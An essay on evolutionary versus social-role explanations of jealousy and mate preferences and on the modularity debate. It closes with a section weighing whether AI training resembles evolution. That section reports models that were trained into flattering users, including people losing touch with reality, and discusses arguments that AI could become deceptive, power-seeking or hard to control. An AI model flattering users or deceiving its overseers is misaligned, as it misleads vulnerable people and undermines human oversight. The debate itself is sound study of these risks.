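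The results supported the prediction about fathers fairly well, since people judged infidelity more severely where fathers did more for their children. The link was clearest for unfaithful husbands. For unfaithful wives it ran in the same direction, but the 89% intervals included zero both for the time fathers gave and for what they provided. The results therefore support the part of the theory about losing a father's help more firmly than the better-known part about raising another man's child. The researchers had also expected people to mind infidelity less where women outnumbered men, but found no clear effect when they tested this on its own.

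With only 11 populations, it is hard to separate the effect of fathers' care from the effects of other social factors that vary with it. People were also more tolerant where extramarital sex was common, and a social-role theorist could argue that the way a society organises marriage and work shapes both fathers' duties and attitudes to infidelity. Still, evolutionary psychologists published their prediction decades earlier, whereas a social-role theorist would be explaining the results after seeing them.

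### What people say they want in a partner

Researchers studying mate preferences initially agreed about the facts. For *Sex Differences in Human Mate Preferences* (1989), Buss surveyed 10,047 people in 37 samples from 33 countries. Women valued good financial prospects more than men did in 36 of the 37 samples. Men valued good looks more than women did in all but a few samples. In every sample, men preferred younger partners and women preferred older ones. Buss took this consistency as support for the evolutionary explanation.

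Alice Eagly and Wendy Wood reanalysed these data in *The Origins of Sex Differences in Human Behavior* (1999), comparing the sex differences with a United Nations index of women's share of political and economic power. Where women had more power, the sexes differed less in how much they valued earning capacity (a correlation of about −0.4) and especially in the ages they preferred (about −0.7). They also differed less in how much they valued a good housekeeper, which men valued more. The difference in how much they valued looks showed no such trend.

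So the data Buss had used favoured social roles on three of the four preferences. The evidence was strong for age but fairly weak for earnings, where a correlation of −0.43 across 37 samples is compatible with a true value from about −0.12 to −0.66, even if we treat the samples as independent.

Marcel Zentner and Klaudia Mitura found stronger support for social roles in *Stepping Out of the Caveman's Shadow* (2012). They used a newer index of gender equality and surveyed 3,177 people in ten countries, then repeated the analysis with Buss's data from 31 countries. In both datasets, men's and women's preferences differed less overall in countries where the sexes were more equal.

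Data from two larger sets of countries did not support this. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2019) surveyed 3,073 people in 36 countries and found little evidence that sex differences in preferences for physical attractiveness and good earning capacity are smaller in more gender-equal countries. One of their analyses suggested a smaller difference in the preference for earning capacity, but the result did not hold after corrections for the number of tests and for the relatedness of neighbouring countries.

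Walter, Conroy-Beam and colleagues (2020) tested both theories with 14,399 people in *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Across 45 Countries*. Women again cared more about financial prospects and men more about looks and youth. Gender equality did not reliably predict the size of these differences, but people's actual partners were closer to them in age in more equal countries. This supports the social-role explanation of age gaps but gives little support to its explanation of the preference for earnings, at least across the range of equality that exists today. Women earn less than men even in the most equal countries, so the study cannot show what people would prefer if women earned as much as men.

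In *Sex differences in human mate preferences vary across sex ratios*, Walter, Conroy-Beam and colleagues (2021) used the same survey to test whether preferences vary with the sex ratio. They reasoned that people can be more demanding where potential partners are plentiful and competitors few. Both men and women did report higher standards for looks and resources where the other sex was more abundant. Evolutionary theorists predict this by analogy with other animals, but an economist might predict it too without knowing anything about evolution.

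### Whom people choose

All these surveys record what people say they want. Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel, in *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Revisited* (2008), compared this with whom people liked when they met. In their study, 163 students stated their preferences and then went on four-minute speed dates. Beforehand, men attached more importance to looks and women to earning prospects, as usual. On the dates, looks affected men's and women's interest about equally, and so did earning prospects. The students' stated preferences also predicted little about which qualities attracted them.

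Eastwick and colleagues combined 97 studies in 2014, some of established couples. How positively people regarded a partner or potential partner correlated at about 0.40 with that person's attractiveness and about 0.10 with their earning prospects. Each correlation differed by only about 0.03 between men and women. *Sharing and Receiving Eye-Contact Predicts Mate Choice After a 5-Minute Conversation*, a speed-dating study of 60 people, also cites repeated findings that attractiveness is among the best predictors of choice in both sexes.

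Defenders of the evolutionary account replied that students at a speed-dating event are nearly all young, presentable and headed for decent jobs. If women mainly want to avoid men with very poor prospects, an event without such men will not reveal it. Norman Li and colleagues tested this in 2013 by including people of low status or low attractiveness. As expected, women were more put off by low status and men by unattractiveness. This favours the evolutionary account of first choices, but it also fits social-role theory, since a woman who depends on a husband's income has reason to avoid a man without one.

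A study of more realistic dates gave less support to a sex difference in the preference for youth. In *No Gender Differences in Attraction to Young Partners* (2025), Eastwick, Finkel and colleagues analysed about 4,500 blind dates that a matchmaking service had arranged for people looking for a long-term partner. Women had told the service that they wanted older men, yet after the dates both sexes were slightly more attracted to younger partners, and about equally so. Neither theory predicted this. Women may be following a social expectation when they say they want an older man. An evolutionary psychologist could answer that youth is attractive in both sexes, and that women accept an older man when he brings other advantages. But in that case, women's stated preference is poor evidence of an evolved liking for older men.

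*A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (2025), another study by Eastwick and colleagues, covered 10,358 people in 43 countries. It compared how important people said a quality was with how strongly it predicted their feelings about a partner. Both sexes, but especially women, underestimated how much looks mattered to them. Women overestimated how much earning potential mattered, and men underestimated it. Much of the well-known sex difference in mate preferences is therefore in what people say they want.

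People's ideals were not useless, however. Partners who matched someone's overall pattern of preferences across 35 qualities received better evaluations, with a standardised effect of 0.19, or 0.11 after the researchers allowed for the fact that nearly everyone likes the same good qualities. For single qualities, the average effect was only 0.04. Conroy-Beam, Buss and colleagues (2019), in *Contrasting Computational Models of Mate Preference Integration Across 45 Countries*, offer a reason to expect this. They simulated several ways in which people might combine their preferences, and the results best fitted a model in which people judge a partner by the total distance from their ideal:

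distance = √[(ideal₁ − partner₁)² + (ideal₂ − partner₂)² + …]

A partner who misses the ideal by 3 on one quality and 4 on another is at a distance of 5 from it. Correcting the first fault entirely reduces the distance only to 4, and with 35 qualities instead of two, a single correction usually matters even less. Income alone can therefore have a weak effect even if people have a real preference for it. But this doesn't defend the claim that men and women differ in that preference, because if they did, income should still have affected them at least slightly differently.

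### Why more surveys would not settle it

Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues (2025) published answers from 117,293 people in 175 countries in *Cross-cultural data on romantic love and mate preferences*. If the answers show that women care more than men about a partner's income, that will hardly help decide between the two theories, because both predict it about equally well. The same applies to jealousy. *Sexual and Emotional Infidelity*, a retrospective on the 1992 paper, describes the sex difference in jealousy as robust and replicable. Later evidence largely supports this, but it concerns whether the difference exists more than what caused it.

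Researchers learned more from comparisons where the theories made different predictions. Age gaps between partners narrow as gender equality rises, as social-role theorists predicted, but stated preferences for a partner's earnings mostly do not change with it. Jealousy is greater where fathers do more for their children, as evolutionary psychologists predicted, but which sign of a threat to the relationship troubles women most varies from place to place. Each theory may therefore be right about different parts of the same behaviour.

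The new data could still help if researchers used them to study variation. Countries differ in religion, wealth and much else, so following one country through a rapid change in women's earnings would be a better test than comparing countries. If social roles explain why the sexes differ in their preference for a good earner, the difference should shrink as each new generation grows up with the new division of labour. If the difference stayed the same after women's incomes had caught up with men's, it would be hard to explain by social roles.

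## Is the mind built of special-purpose mechanisms, and what do language models show?

Women judged emotional infidelity by what it implied about sex, and DeSteno and colleagues attributed this to a general ability to reason rather than to a jealousy module. The same disagreement applies to every motive that evolutionary psychologists infer. If each problem our ancestors faced left its own mechanism in the mind, a researcher could derive a list of human motives from a list of those problems. But if people acquire most of what they want through one general-purpose learning mechanism, the researcher could infer much less from that list, and would also have to know what people find rewarding before they learn anything and what they go on to experience.

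Tooby and Cosmides think that natural selection produced many separate mechanisms in the mind. The strong form of this view, which philosophers call massive modularity, is that the mind consists entirely or mostly of evolved modules, even in the parts that reason and make decisions. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose 1983 book started the modern debate about modules, had made a more modest claim. He thought the systems for perception and language were modular, but passed their results to a central system that could use anything a person knows to form a belief. For example, a detective might identify a murderer by remembering a fact about tides, though nobody could have said in advance that tides would matter.

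### Three arguments for massive modularity

One argument for special-purpose mechanisms compares the mind to the body, where the heart pumps blood, the liver removes toxins, and no organ does everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that evolution builds complex systems gradually and that such systems need separate parts, so the mind, as a complex biological system, must have them too.

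This makes it likely that the mind has parts, but a part need not serve only one purpose. Selection produced the hand, and people use it to throw, sew and wave. Downes points out that selection can favour flexible responses in unpredictable environments, so flexibility may be an adaptation. Evolutionary psychologists answer that people are flexible because many specialised mechanisms work together.

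The argument from computation starts from the difficulty of solving problems without prior guidance. Suppose a child could use 20 yes-or-no cues to decide whom to trust. The cues can occur in more than a million combinations (2²⁰). A mechanism that looked only at the three cues that mattered would have to deal with eight (2³). *Modularity in Cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006) argues that selection should favour narrow mechanisms because they can have information about their problems built in.

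Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, adds that there is no general standard of success for a learner to aim at. Success in choosing food differs from success in choosing a mate, and evolutionary theory is needed to define each. Fodor objects that evolutionary psychologists assume this without argument, and that true belief could be a general standard because it is useful for almost anything. Barrett and Kurzban reply that selection favours whatever helps an organism reproduce, whether or not it involves true beliefs.

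Fodor's objection is somewhat persuasive about reasoning but much less so about motives. Someone could know every fact about their brother and still not want to help him, so something other than true beliefs has to make them care about his welfare.

Two other critics question whether specialised results require specialised mechanisms. Buller points out that the immune system, a single general system, can produce antibodies to fit a wide variety of germs, including new ones. Buller suggests that social learning could also produce many specific solutions. The philosopher Richard Samuels describes a "library model", in which the mind holds specialised information on many subjects but uses one general process to reason about all of it. This model conflicts with massive modularity, but it need not prevent anyone from inferring motives. If people inherited the information that snakes are dangerous,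 along with a wish to avoid danger, they would avoid snakes however general their reasoning was.

The argument from the poverty of the stimulus comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that children know more grammar than they could have worked out from what they hear. To turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front. A child who had heard only simple sentences might be expected to move the first one and say "Is the man who tall is happy?", but children seldom make this mistake. Chomsky concluded that part of grammar is innate rather than learned. Cosmides and Tooby extend the argument to other abilities. They argue that nobody has enough time or information to learn from scratch to solve all of life's problems.

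Fodor accepted that such arguments can show that something is innate, but denied that they show it is a module, because people could inherit a general learning mechanism. The philosopher Kim Sterelny thinks language may be a special case. In Sterelny's view, children learn most other skills as apprentices do, in surroundings that earlier generations have filled with tools, examples and experienced people. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes similarly thinks that people learn to understand one another's thoughts from their culture, much as they learn to read.

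The argument for built-in mechanisms is strongest where a learner gets no feedback. A child who mistakes a playmate for a brother may never find out, which is why Lieberman and colleagues thought natural selection must have built in the cues to kinship. An apprentice who makes a bad spear soon learns of the mistake, so Sterelny and Heyes's alternative is more plausible for skills than for motives whose benefits appear only in the number of one's descendants.

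### What counts as a module?

The two sides have also disagreed about what "module" means. Fodor listed nine features that modules tend to have, such as being fast and automatic, and gave most weight to one he called encapsulation. A system is encapsulated if it cannot use everything the person knows. Visual illusions are the usual example. Two identical drawings of a monster look different in size if one seems to stand further down a corridor, and they still look different after the viewer has measured them.

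Barrett and Kurzban drop these requirements and define a module as a mechanism that has a specialised function and accepts only certain kinds of input. Such a module can be slow and can draw on information from all over the mind. Fodor had objected, among other things, that if the mind has one module for triangles and another for squares, something less specialised must first look at every shape and send it to the right module. Barrett and Kurzban answer this objection by comparing modules to enzymes. Many enzymes float in the same fluid, and each acts only on molecules that fit it, so nothing has to sort the molecules first.

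The looser definition makes massive modularity easier to defend but less informative. Barrett and Kurzban count even a general rule of logic as specialised. The rule for concluding "q" from "if p then q" and "p" applies to any subject, but it accepts only statements of that form. By this standard, a single mechanism that learned everything from reward and punishment could also count as a module, since it would accept only experiences followed by one or the other. A mind made entirely of such modules may or may not have a separate motive for each ancestral problem.

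In *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021) recommend that researchers who use the word "modularity" say what kind of description they mean. One can describe a mind as a person who believes and wants things, as a set of mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs, or as brain tissue. Pietraszewski and Wertz argue that Fodor was describing persons, while evolutionary psychologists were describing mechanisms. For Fodor, a module was a part of the mind that "you" can neither inspect nor control, so a mind made only of modules sounded to his followers like a person with nobody in charge. At the level of mechanisms, there is no "you" for a module to be separate from.

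They also think it makes little sense to ask how many mechanisms a mind has. The digestive system is a mechanism, and so are the intestine and the tiny projections that line it. The number depends on how finely one divides the functions, which is the grain problem again. If they are right, counting modules can't give anyone a definite list of motives.

Pietraszewski and Wertz go on to call massive modularity "boringly axiomatic", because natural selection is the only known source of complex mechanisms. Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, replies that this changes the subject. Many people on both sides meant by a module something that handles a narrow range of information, and whether all mental mechanisms are narrow is a question for experiments. Darwin's theory does not settle it. To show this, Egeland uses a simplified form of the Price equation, which describes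 how selection changes the average value of a trait z:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / average w

Here w is fitness, and the covariance Cov(w, z) measures how much fitness and the trait rise and fall together. Suppose half the population has z = 0 and one child each, while the other half has z = 1 and three children each. Average fitness is 2 and the covariance is 0.5, so the average z rises by 0.5/2 = 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.75. The calculation is the same whether z is a narrow talent for spotting cheats or a general talent for learning.

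Egeland suggests testing the question through predictions. If people have a general mental ability, those who do well on one kind of mental test should tend to do well on others. Intelligence researchers have long known that they do. This finding supports some general ability, although good health or schooling could also improve many separate mechanisms at once. It also does not rule out specialised mechanisms, such as the one evolutionary psychologists have cited most often, for detecting cheats.

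### Detecting cheats with four cards

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, B, 2 and 5. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 2 on the other. The answer is A and 5, because only an A paired with a number other than 2 would break the rule. Usually fewer than one person in five gets this right, and many choose A and 2.

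People do much better with some other rules of the same form. If the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and the cards show a beer, a cola, a 24-year-old and a 16-year-old, most people correctly check the beer and the 16-year-old.

Cosmides attributed the difference to a problem our ancestors faced. People who exchange favours do badly if others give nothing back, so selection should have produced a mechanism for detecting anyone who takes a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. The drinking rule fits this pattern, but it is also familiar, so people may simply remember cases of under-age drinking. Cosmides therefore invented rules that no participant could have seen before. One was that any man who eats cassava root must have a facial tattoo. In one story, cassava was a prized food that men had to earn with a tattoo. In another, the rule merely described where people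 lived, since tattooed men might live where cassava grew.

Cosmides also reversed some of the rules. With the rule "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root," the logically correct choice is to check the man with a tattoo and the man eating something else, neither of whom can be a cheat. The possible cheats are still the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo, so people's choices show whether they are reasoning logically or looking for cheats. Each of the four experiments had 24 Harvard students. In the table, the first figure is for rules presented as laws and the second is for rules presented as private bargains.

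| Rule | Chose the logically correct cards | Chose the two possible cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar bargain or law | 75%, 71% | The same cards |
| Unfamiliar bargain or law, reversed | 4%, 0% | 67%, 75% |
| Unfamiliar description | 21%, 25% | Does not apply |
| Familiar description, about transport | 46%, 38% | Does not apply |

The most striking result is for the reversed rules. Most students chose the same combination for these rules, and in all four experiments that combination appeared only once among the answers to all the other problems. The results are strong evidence against the idea that people do well only on familiar rules. *Darwinian algorithms and the Wason selection task* (1993) replicated the basic effect in four experiments with 760 people.

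People's answers also depend on whose perspective they take. Barrett and Kurzban describe a version with the rule that an employee who has worked for 15 years receives a pension. People who imagine themselves as workers look for employers who withhold earned pensions, while people who imagine themselves as the employer look for workers with pensions they have not earned. The logically correct answer is the same for both groups, but each group looks for the people who might be cheating it.

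These experiments leave open how specialised the mechanism is. The psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed that people learn a general scheme for reasoning about permission through long experience. When they gave people an almost content-free rule that anyone who takes action A must first satisfy precondition P, 61% chose the right cards, compared with 19% for a rule about letters and numbers. Cosmides objected that the comparison was unfair because the permission problem restated its rule in other words and the letter problem did not.

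Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, doubt that the task tests reasoning at all. They think people choose whichever cards seem relevant as they take in the story. In one example, a prince boasts that everyone of working age in his country has a job. The case that would refute him, an unemployed person, is easy to picture. 70% of people chose the right cards, even though the story involved no exchange. When the prince said instead that everyone over 65 was without a job, only 25% did.

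They also describe an experiment with the rule that travellers to East Africa must be immunised against cholera. When the rule was in force, 62% of people looked for travellers who might have broken it. When people were told that the rule had lapsed, and asked whether misinformed travellers had obeyed it anyway, only 15% looked for travellers who might have disobeyed it and 71% looked for those who might have obeyed.

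Relevance could also account for Cosmides's reversed rules. In that story, a man who eats cassava without a tattoo is the interesting case whichever way round the rule is stated. Cosmides, Tooby and their colleague Laurence Fiddick replied that when a general mechanism and a specialised one both apply, the specialised one should take over. That may be true, but then the card task is a poor test, because both accounts predict the same choices. Sperber and Girotto also accept evolutionary explanations, and think that the ability to judge what a speaker means is itself an evolved module.

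*Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning* (2014) also mentions a patient with brain damage, known as R.M., who scored 70% on rules about taking precautions, about as well as other people, but 31 percentage points lower on rules about social exchange. Both kinds of rule state what someone must do, so a single scheme for reasoning about duties does not easily explain the gap. But one patient is weak evidence, and the gap shows at most that an adult brain handles the two kinds of rule differently, not that natural selection separated them. Cosmides acknowledged that the card experiments do not test how the specialised procedures develop.

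### Language models on the same task

A language model has no ancestors who were cheated, so researchers can ask whether it shows the same pattern without the history that is supposed to explain it. Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues made an early attempt, first released in 2022 and published in 2024. Seals and Shalin (2023) report in *Evaluating the Deductive Competence of Large Language Models* that the model Chinchilla solved half of the card problems with realistic rules but did no better than chance on unrealistic ones.

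Seals and Shalin separated social rules from other realistic rules and tested four small language models. The models did better on the social rules but solved only about 30% of them, compared with about 70% for people in earlier research and one in six for guessing. Whether a rule was familiar made no clear difference. Reversing the social rules lowered the models' scores, just as it had led Cosmides's students to give fewer logically correct answers. But the reversal may have confused the models, so the lower scores are not evidence that they were looking for cheats.

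Newer models are far more accurate. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave 160 problems to nine models that anyone can download. Half the problems had rules about what people must or must not do, such as "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves." The other half had descriptive rules that paired things arbitrarily. All nine models did better on the rules about duties. The larger of two OpenAI models solved every duty problem and 70% of the descriptive ones. One version of Qwen 3 solved 97.5% and 52.5%, respectively, and the smallest model, a version of Google's Gemma 3, solved 17.5% and 12.5%.

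Some of the models' mistakes also resembled human ones. If the rule is that a card with an odd number does *not* have a capital letter on the other side, people tend to choose the odd number and the capital, as they would without the "not". They seem to pick the cards that the rule mentions. Abe and colleagues found that the models had a similar tendency with rules about duties.

Their comparison is less controlled than Cosmides's, which put the same strange rule into two different stories. Their rules about duties made ordinary sense and their descriptive rules did not, so the models may do better on the duty rules simply because those rules are meaningful. The rule about the nurse's gloves is also a precaution rather than a bargain, so the results do not bear directly on a mechanism for detecting cheats.

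Even a perfect match between a language model's answers and human answers would reveal little about where the human pattern comes from. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people write a great deal about cheats, debts and broken promises. A model could learn the pattern from that text whether people inherited a mechanism for detecting cheats or learned to look for them from experience. But a general learner such as a language model can come to treat duties differently from descriptions, so this difference alone is not enough to show that a mind inherited a special mechanism for duties.

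### Learning grammar from examples

Language models bear more directly on grammar. Their developers do not build in nouns, verbs or rules for forming questions, and similar networks can process images and predict the shapes of proteins. Yet the models write long, complicated sentences with hardly any grammatical mistakes. This refutes the strongest version of the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, the claim that no general learner could learn grammar from examples alone. It also makes language a less convincing exception to Sterelny's view that we can explain most skills without innate modules.

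Chomsky's claim was about children, however, and a child hears fewer than 100 million words by about the age of 13, while developers train large models on trillions. A model trained on 10 trillion words gets at least 100,000 times as many as the child. To close this gap, a group of researchers started the BabyLM Challenge in 2023, a competition in which entrants train models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder division. One test uses pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here." The best entries assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in most pairs.

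A general learner can acquire much of grammar from roughly as many words as a child hears. This is good evidence against the view that those words contain too little information to learn grammar from, but weaker evidence about how children learn. In the early competitions, entrants could run their models through the same text as many times as they liked, and much of that text was tidier than speech. But a child can see what people are talking about and can ask questions. The networks are not blank slates either, because engineers tried many designs and kept the ones that learned language well.

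Training can also produce specialised parts inside a general network. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described components of language models that they named induction heads. If an unusual name such as "Zora Quill" has appeared in a text and "Zora" appears again, these components find the earlier occurrence and make the model more likely to predict "Quill" next. They form early in training without anyone designing them, because copying repeated sequences improves the model's predictions.

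For this reason, a specialised mechanism in an adult is poor evidence that the mechanism was innate, as the example of the brain region for reading shows. R.M.'s difficulty with bargains could come from damage to a learned mechanism. If AI training can likewise produce separate mechanisms for separate tasks, it might also produce several motives that become active in different contexts.

### Skills and motives

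All this evidence concerns what a learner can do, and a learner can have a skill without the motive that usually goes with it in people. A model that correctly picks out the man with cassava and no tattoo in the card task might not mind being cheated. In Pietraszewski and Wertz's description, the proposed cheater-detection mechanism takes in events where someone tries to gain a benefit without meeting the requirement for it, and passes what it detects to other systems, which organise a response. The anger and the wish to punish would have to come from those other systems, which the card task does not test.

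Grammar is also unusually easy to learn from examples. In pretraining, a model predicts a word and is immediately corrected against the actual text, billions of times. A child gets no comparable correction for wanting the wrong things. Someone who felt no special concern for a sister would get no signal that this was a mistake, although over many generations people like that would have left fewer copies of their genes. The success of language models is therefore a much stronger argument against innate grammar than against innate motives.

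A few innate motives could still lead to many learned ones. Our prehistoric ancestors did not want money, but most people today do, because they have learned that it brings food, comfort and other people's respect. It would be a mistake to give the desire for money its own module, or to conclude that nothing innate lies behind it. Selection may also have solved several problems with one mechanism, as Lieberman and colleagues propose for the kinship index. A list of ancestral problems can therefore suggest which motives to look for, but researchers have to study living people to find out which motives are innate and which share a mechanism.

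## Is training an AI enough like evolution for the comparison to hold?

A language model can acquire human skills without human motives, but training may still give it other motives. People who expect those motives to differ from what developers intended often argue from human evolution, which selected for reproductive success but produced people who want many other things. Critics think training is more like some other process, such as raising a child or breeding dogs.

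### Squirrels and flattery

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the case for the comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a supplement on the book's website. They begin with squirrels. Those that hid nuts were more likely to survive the winter, so selection favoured an urge to hide them. To hide nuts as a deliberate way of having descendants, a squirrel would have to understand winter, eating and reproduction, and squirrels had to survive winters long before any animal could do that. The urge evolved first because it was a much smaller change. It is also crude. In a handful of studies, squirrels failed to recover more than 70% of the nuts they had hidden.

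Yudkowsky and Soares think that gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a network's values in training, works much like evolution. It strengthens whatever improves the score immediately, and a shallow impulse is often easier to find than the goal the developers intended. In one of their examples, training often rewarded models for flattering users, and some models went on flattering people who were losing touch with reality. The training data did not distinguish helping people from getting them to say they had been helped. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and that a superintelligent system would pursue something nobody intended, with human extinction as a side effect.

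The CoinRun agent shows, without any comparison to biology, that training can produce a motive other than the intended one. Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on the human example for their further claim that the learned motives will be alien to us.

### Learning within a lifetime

The AI researcher Quintin Pope objects that AI training is more like a person's learning than like evolution. Evolution shaped human values only indirectly, by selecting genes that build a brain with a way of learning and with reward circuitry, the wiring that makes some experiences pleasant and others painful. The brain then learns what to value from experience. Training an AI resembles this learning because it directly changes the network that does the thinking.

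Genes can shape the brain's connections only indirectly, because the human genome holds too little information to specify each one. The genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 6 billion bits. The brain has about 86 billion neurons with perhaps 1,000 connections each, or 86 trillion connections. That is roughly one bit for every 14,000 connections.

Pope's main point can be put in terms of probability. Let V be a person's values, R their reward circuitry and way of learning, L their experiences, and E the selection pressures on their ancestors. Then

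P(V | R, L, E) = P(V | R, L)

Someone who already knows R and L learns nothing more about V from E. Pope adds that there is far more evidence about learning than about evolution. Psychologists can study billions of people with different brains and upbringings who are acquiring values now, while the human species evolved only once, under conditions that are hard to reconstruct.

Pope also thinks that evolution could not have made people want to spread their genes, because no ancestor had the concept of genetic fitness. Ancestors therefore could not differ in how much they cared about it, and selection cannot act on a trait that does not vary. People easily come to value things they do have concepts of, such as food, friends and dogs. Pope at first gave human learning about 60% of the weight as evidence of how rewards lead to values, and evolution about 4%, but later shifted much of the weight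 to experiments on AI systems.

The link between reward and values seems simpler in human learning. Someone who grew up loving dogs is unlikely to want a world without them, however powerful that person becomes. But Pope does not claim that people pursue reward itself. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed a family member.

The probability argument is sound, but it helps only if we know what kind of rewards produce good values. Human upbringing shows what people come to value under reward circuitry that selection refined over hundreds of millions of years. That may be a poor guide to what an AI will come to value under rewards that developers wrote recently.

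The argument about missing concepts does not carry over to language models either. Our ancestors could not have had the goal of spreading their genes because they had no concept of genes. But a language model has been trained on text about graders and training before it receives its first reward, so it could form the goal of pleasing its grader. The human example may therefore lead people to underestimate how likely models are to seek reward.

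### What genes can build

Pope and another AI researcher, Alex Turner, have argued that genes cannot directly make people afraid of the idea of death, because each brain learns that idea for itself and stores it in a place that genes cannot specify in advance. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replies that genes do not need to target that place. If a genetic variant makes animals slightly better at avoiding death, it will spread, however it affects the brain. Jumping spiders, for example, have extra eyes that detect predators coming from behind. People accept that genes build hands, even though nobody fully understands how they do that either.

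Defenders of the original argument accept that selection favours avoiding death, but they ask how genes get such a motive into a growing brain, since babies blink without learning to but have to learn what death is. The kinship index gives some support to both sides. If Lieberman and colleagues are right, genes can build complicated motives, as Miller would expect, but these motives respond to cues a child can see rather than to relatedness itself.

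Miller's reply weakens Pope's optimism more than it supports the comparison with evolution. If people love their children partly because genes supply a special reward for it, similar experiences alone would not give an AI that love. Its developers would have to supply a similar reward.

A 1991 computer simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman shows how much learning depends on the rewards. Each simulated creature inherited one network that chose its actions and another that evaluated its situation, and it learned to take the actions that led to high ratings from the second network. It received no information about whether those ratings were correct. A creature whose second network gave high ratings to approaching carnivores would get better at approaching them until one ate it. It took many generations of selection to produce creatures with sound ratings. Miller points out that real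 animals acquired their reward systems in the same way, through an enormous number of deaths.

### How far have people strayed?

Other critics doubt that people have strayed very far from what evolution selected for. They say that selection never had a single target, and that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a given time. In sooty English cities, selection favoured dark moths, and when the air cleared it favoured light ones. In humans it favoured the desire to have sex, to have children and to keep those children alive, and most people still want all of these. In one 2022 survey, 78% of people had children or wanted them.

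Contraception was also less of a break with the past than it seems, because foragers limited their families too. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, anthropologists found that 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. On this view, people have always weighed children against other things they wanted, and an AI trained consistently towards one goal might keep to it even more reliably.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that people have abandoned what selection favoured. But Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that the old desires remain, because they argue that the same desires have different results in new circumstances. Falling birth rates support this argument. And a lasting motive is reassuring only if it was the right one to begin with. The CoinRun agent also kept doing what it had learned, which was to run right.

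### Is AI domesticated?

Evolution can also be a model for what happens between training runs, when companies copy, modify and abandon whole systems. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would favour selfish AI systems. He argued that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. He expected competition between companies and countries to favour systems that deceive people and seek power.

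The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that dogs meet the same conditions. People killed dogs that attacked them or kept those dogs from breeding, and many breeds became obedient and gentle. Blind selection tends to produce selfishness, but when people with foresight control reproduction, the result depends on what those people want. They call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction and feral if it has escaped that control. By this definition, today's AI systems are domesticated, because GPT-5 did not evolve from GPT-4 through competition in the wild.

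Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI could be dangerous, since people have bred vicious dogs and an army could breed lethal AI. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced and competed without supervision would be a grave danger. But they doubt that market competition has the same effect as blind selection. Airlines, for example, compete fiercely, yet flying has become safer because passengers and regulators insist on safety.

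The computer scientist Joanna Bryson avoids biological metaphors for engineered systems altogether. In *Engineering and Responsibility* (2025), Bryson argues that people have a different kind of responsibility for what they engineer than for what evolves. This difference is a reason to hold developers to account, but it does not mean they can predict what goals their systems will have.

### The exchange of 2026

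In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in *Evolvable AI* that AI systems might soon evolve by themselves. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. This is close to Boudry and Friederich's distinction, but Müller and colleagues trust breeding less. Farmers selected animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which did not make the animals harder to control. But developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could make them harder to control, since humans control other animals because of their greater cognitive ability.

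Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have far surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program has no information about the people who run it. Boudry and Friederich themselves expect developers to build systems that understand their own situation, because such systems will be more powerful. Those systems would be a better test of whether AI becomes harder to control as it becomes more capable.

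Müller and colleagues also point out that anyone can copy and modify a model whose developers have published it. Boudry replies that medieval farmers bred crops without any central plan, and that many breeders with different tastes are less likely to produce one selfish type. Boudry also considers the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of programs that rewrite their own code, to be domesticated, because humans set the coding tests that decide which versions have descendants.

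In *Reply to Boudry*, published in July 2026, the three researchers argue that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by outward behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system fails badly in one conversation out of 100,000, the chance that 10,000 test conversations will reveal no failure is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90%. A million conversations with users would produce about ten failures.

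In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this is a risk but points out that breeders worked for millennia without understanding genetics. Breeding also had unexpected results, such as the better cognitive abilities that *Are AIs Like Animals?* reports in silver foxes bred for friendliness. A breeder who keeps only the friendliest animals selects for friendly behaviour, whatever the motive behind it. The domestication argument is therefore a reason to doubt that AI systems will become selfish by default, but it does not show what they want instead.

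The two sides disagree most about deception. Müller and colleagues think deception could give AI systems power over people, whether it evolves or emerges from training. Boudry answers that deception in nature benefits genes, whose future depends on its success, but a deployed language model's future does not depend on fooling anyone. In Boudry's view, the model's apparent lies imitate human writing, and companies that notice them retrain the model.

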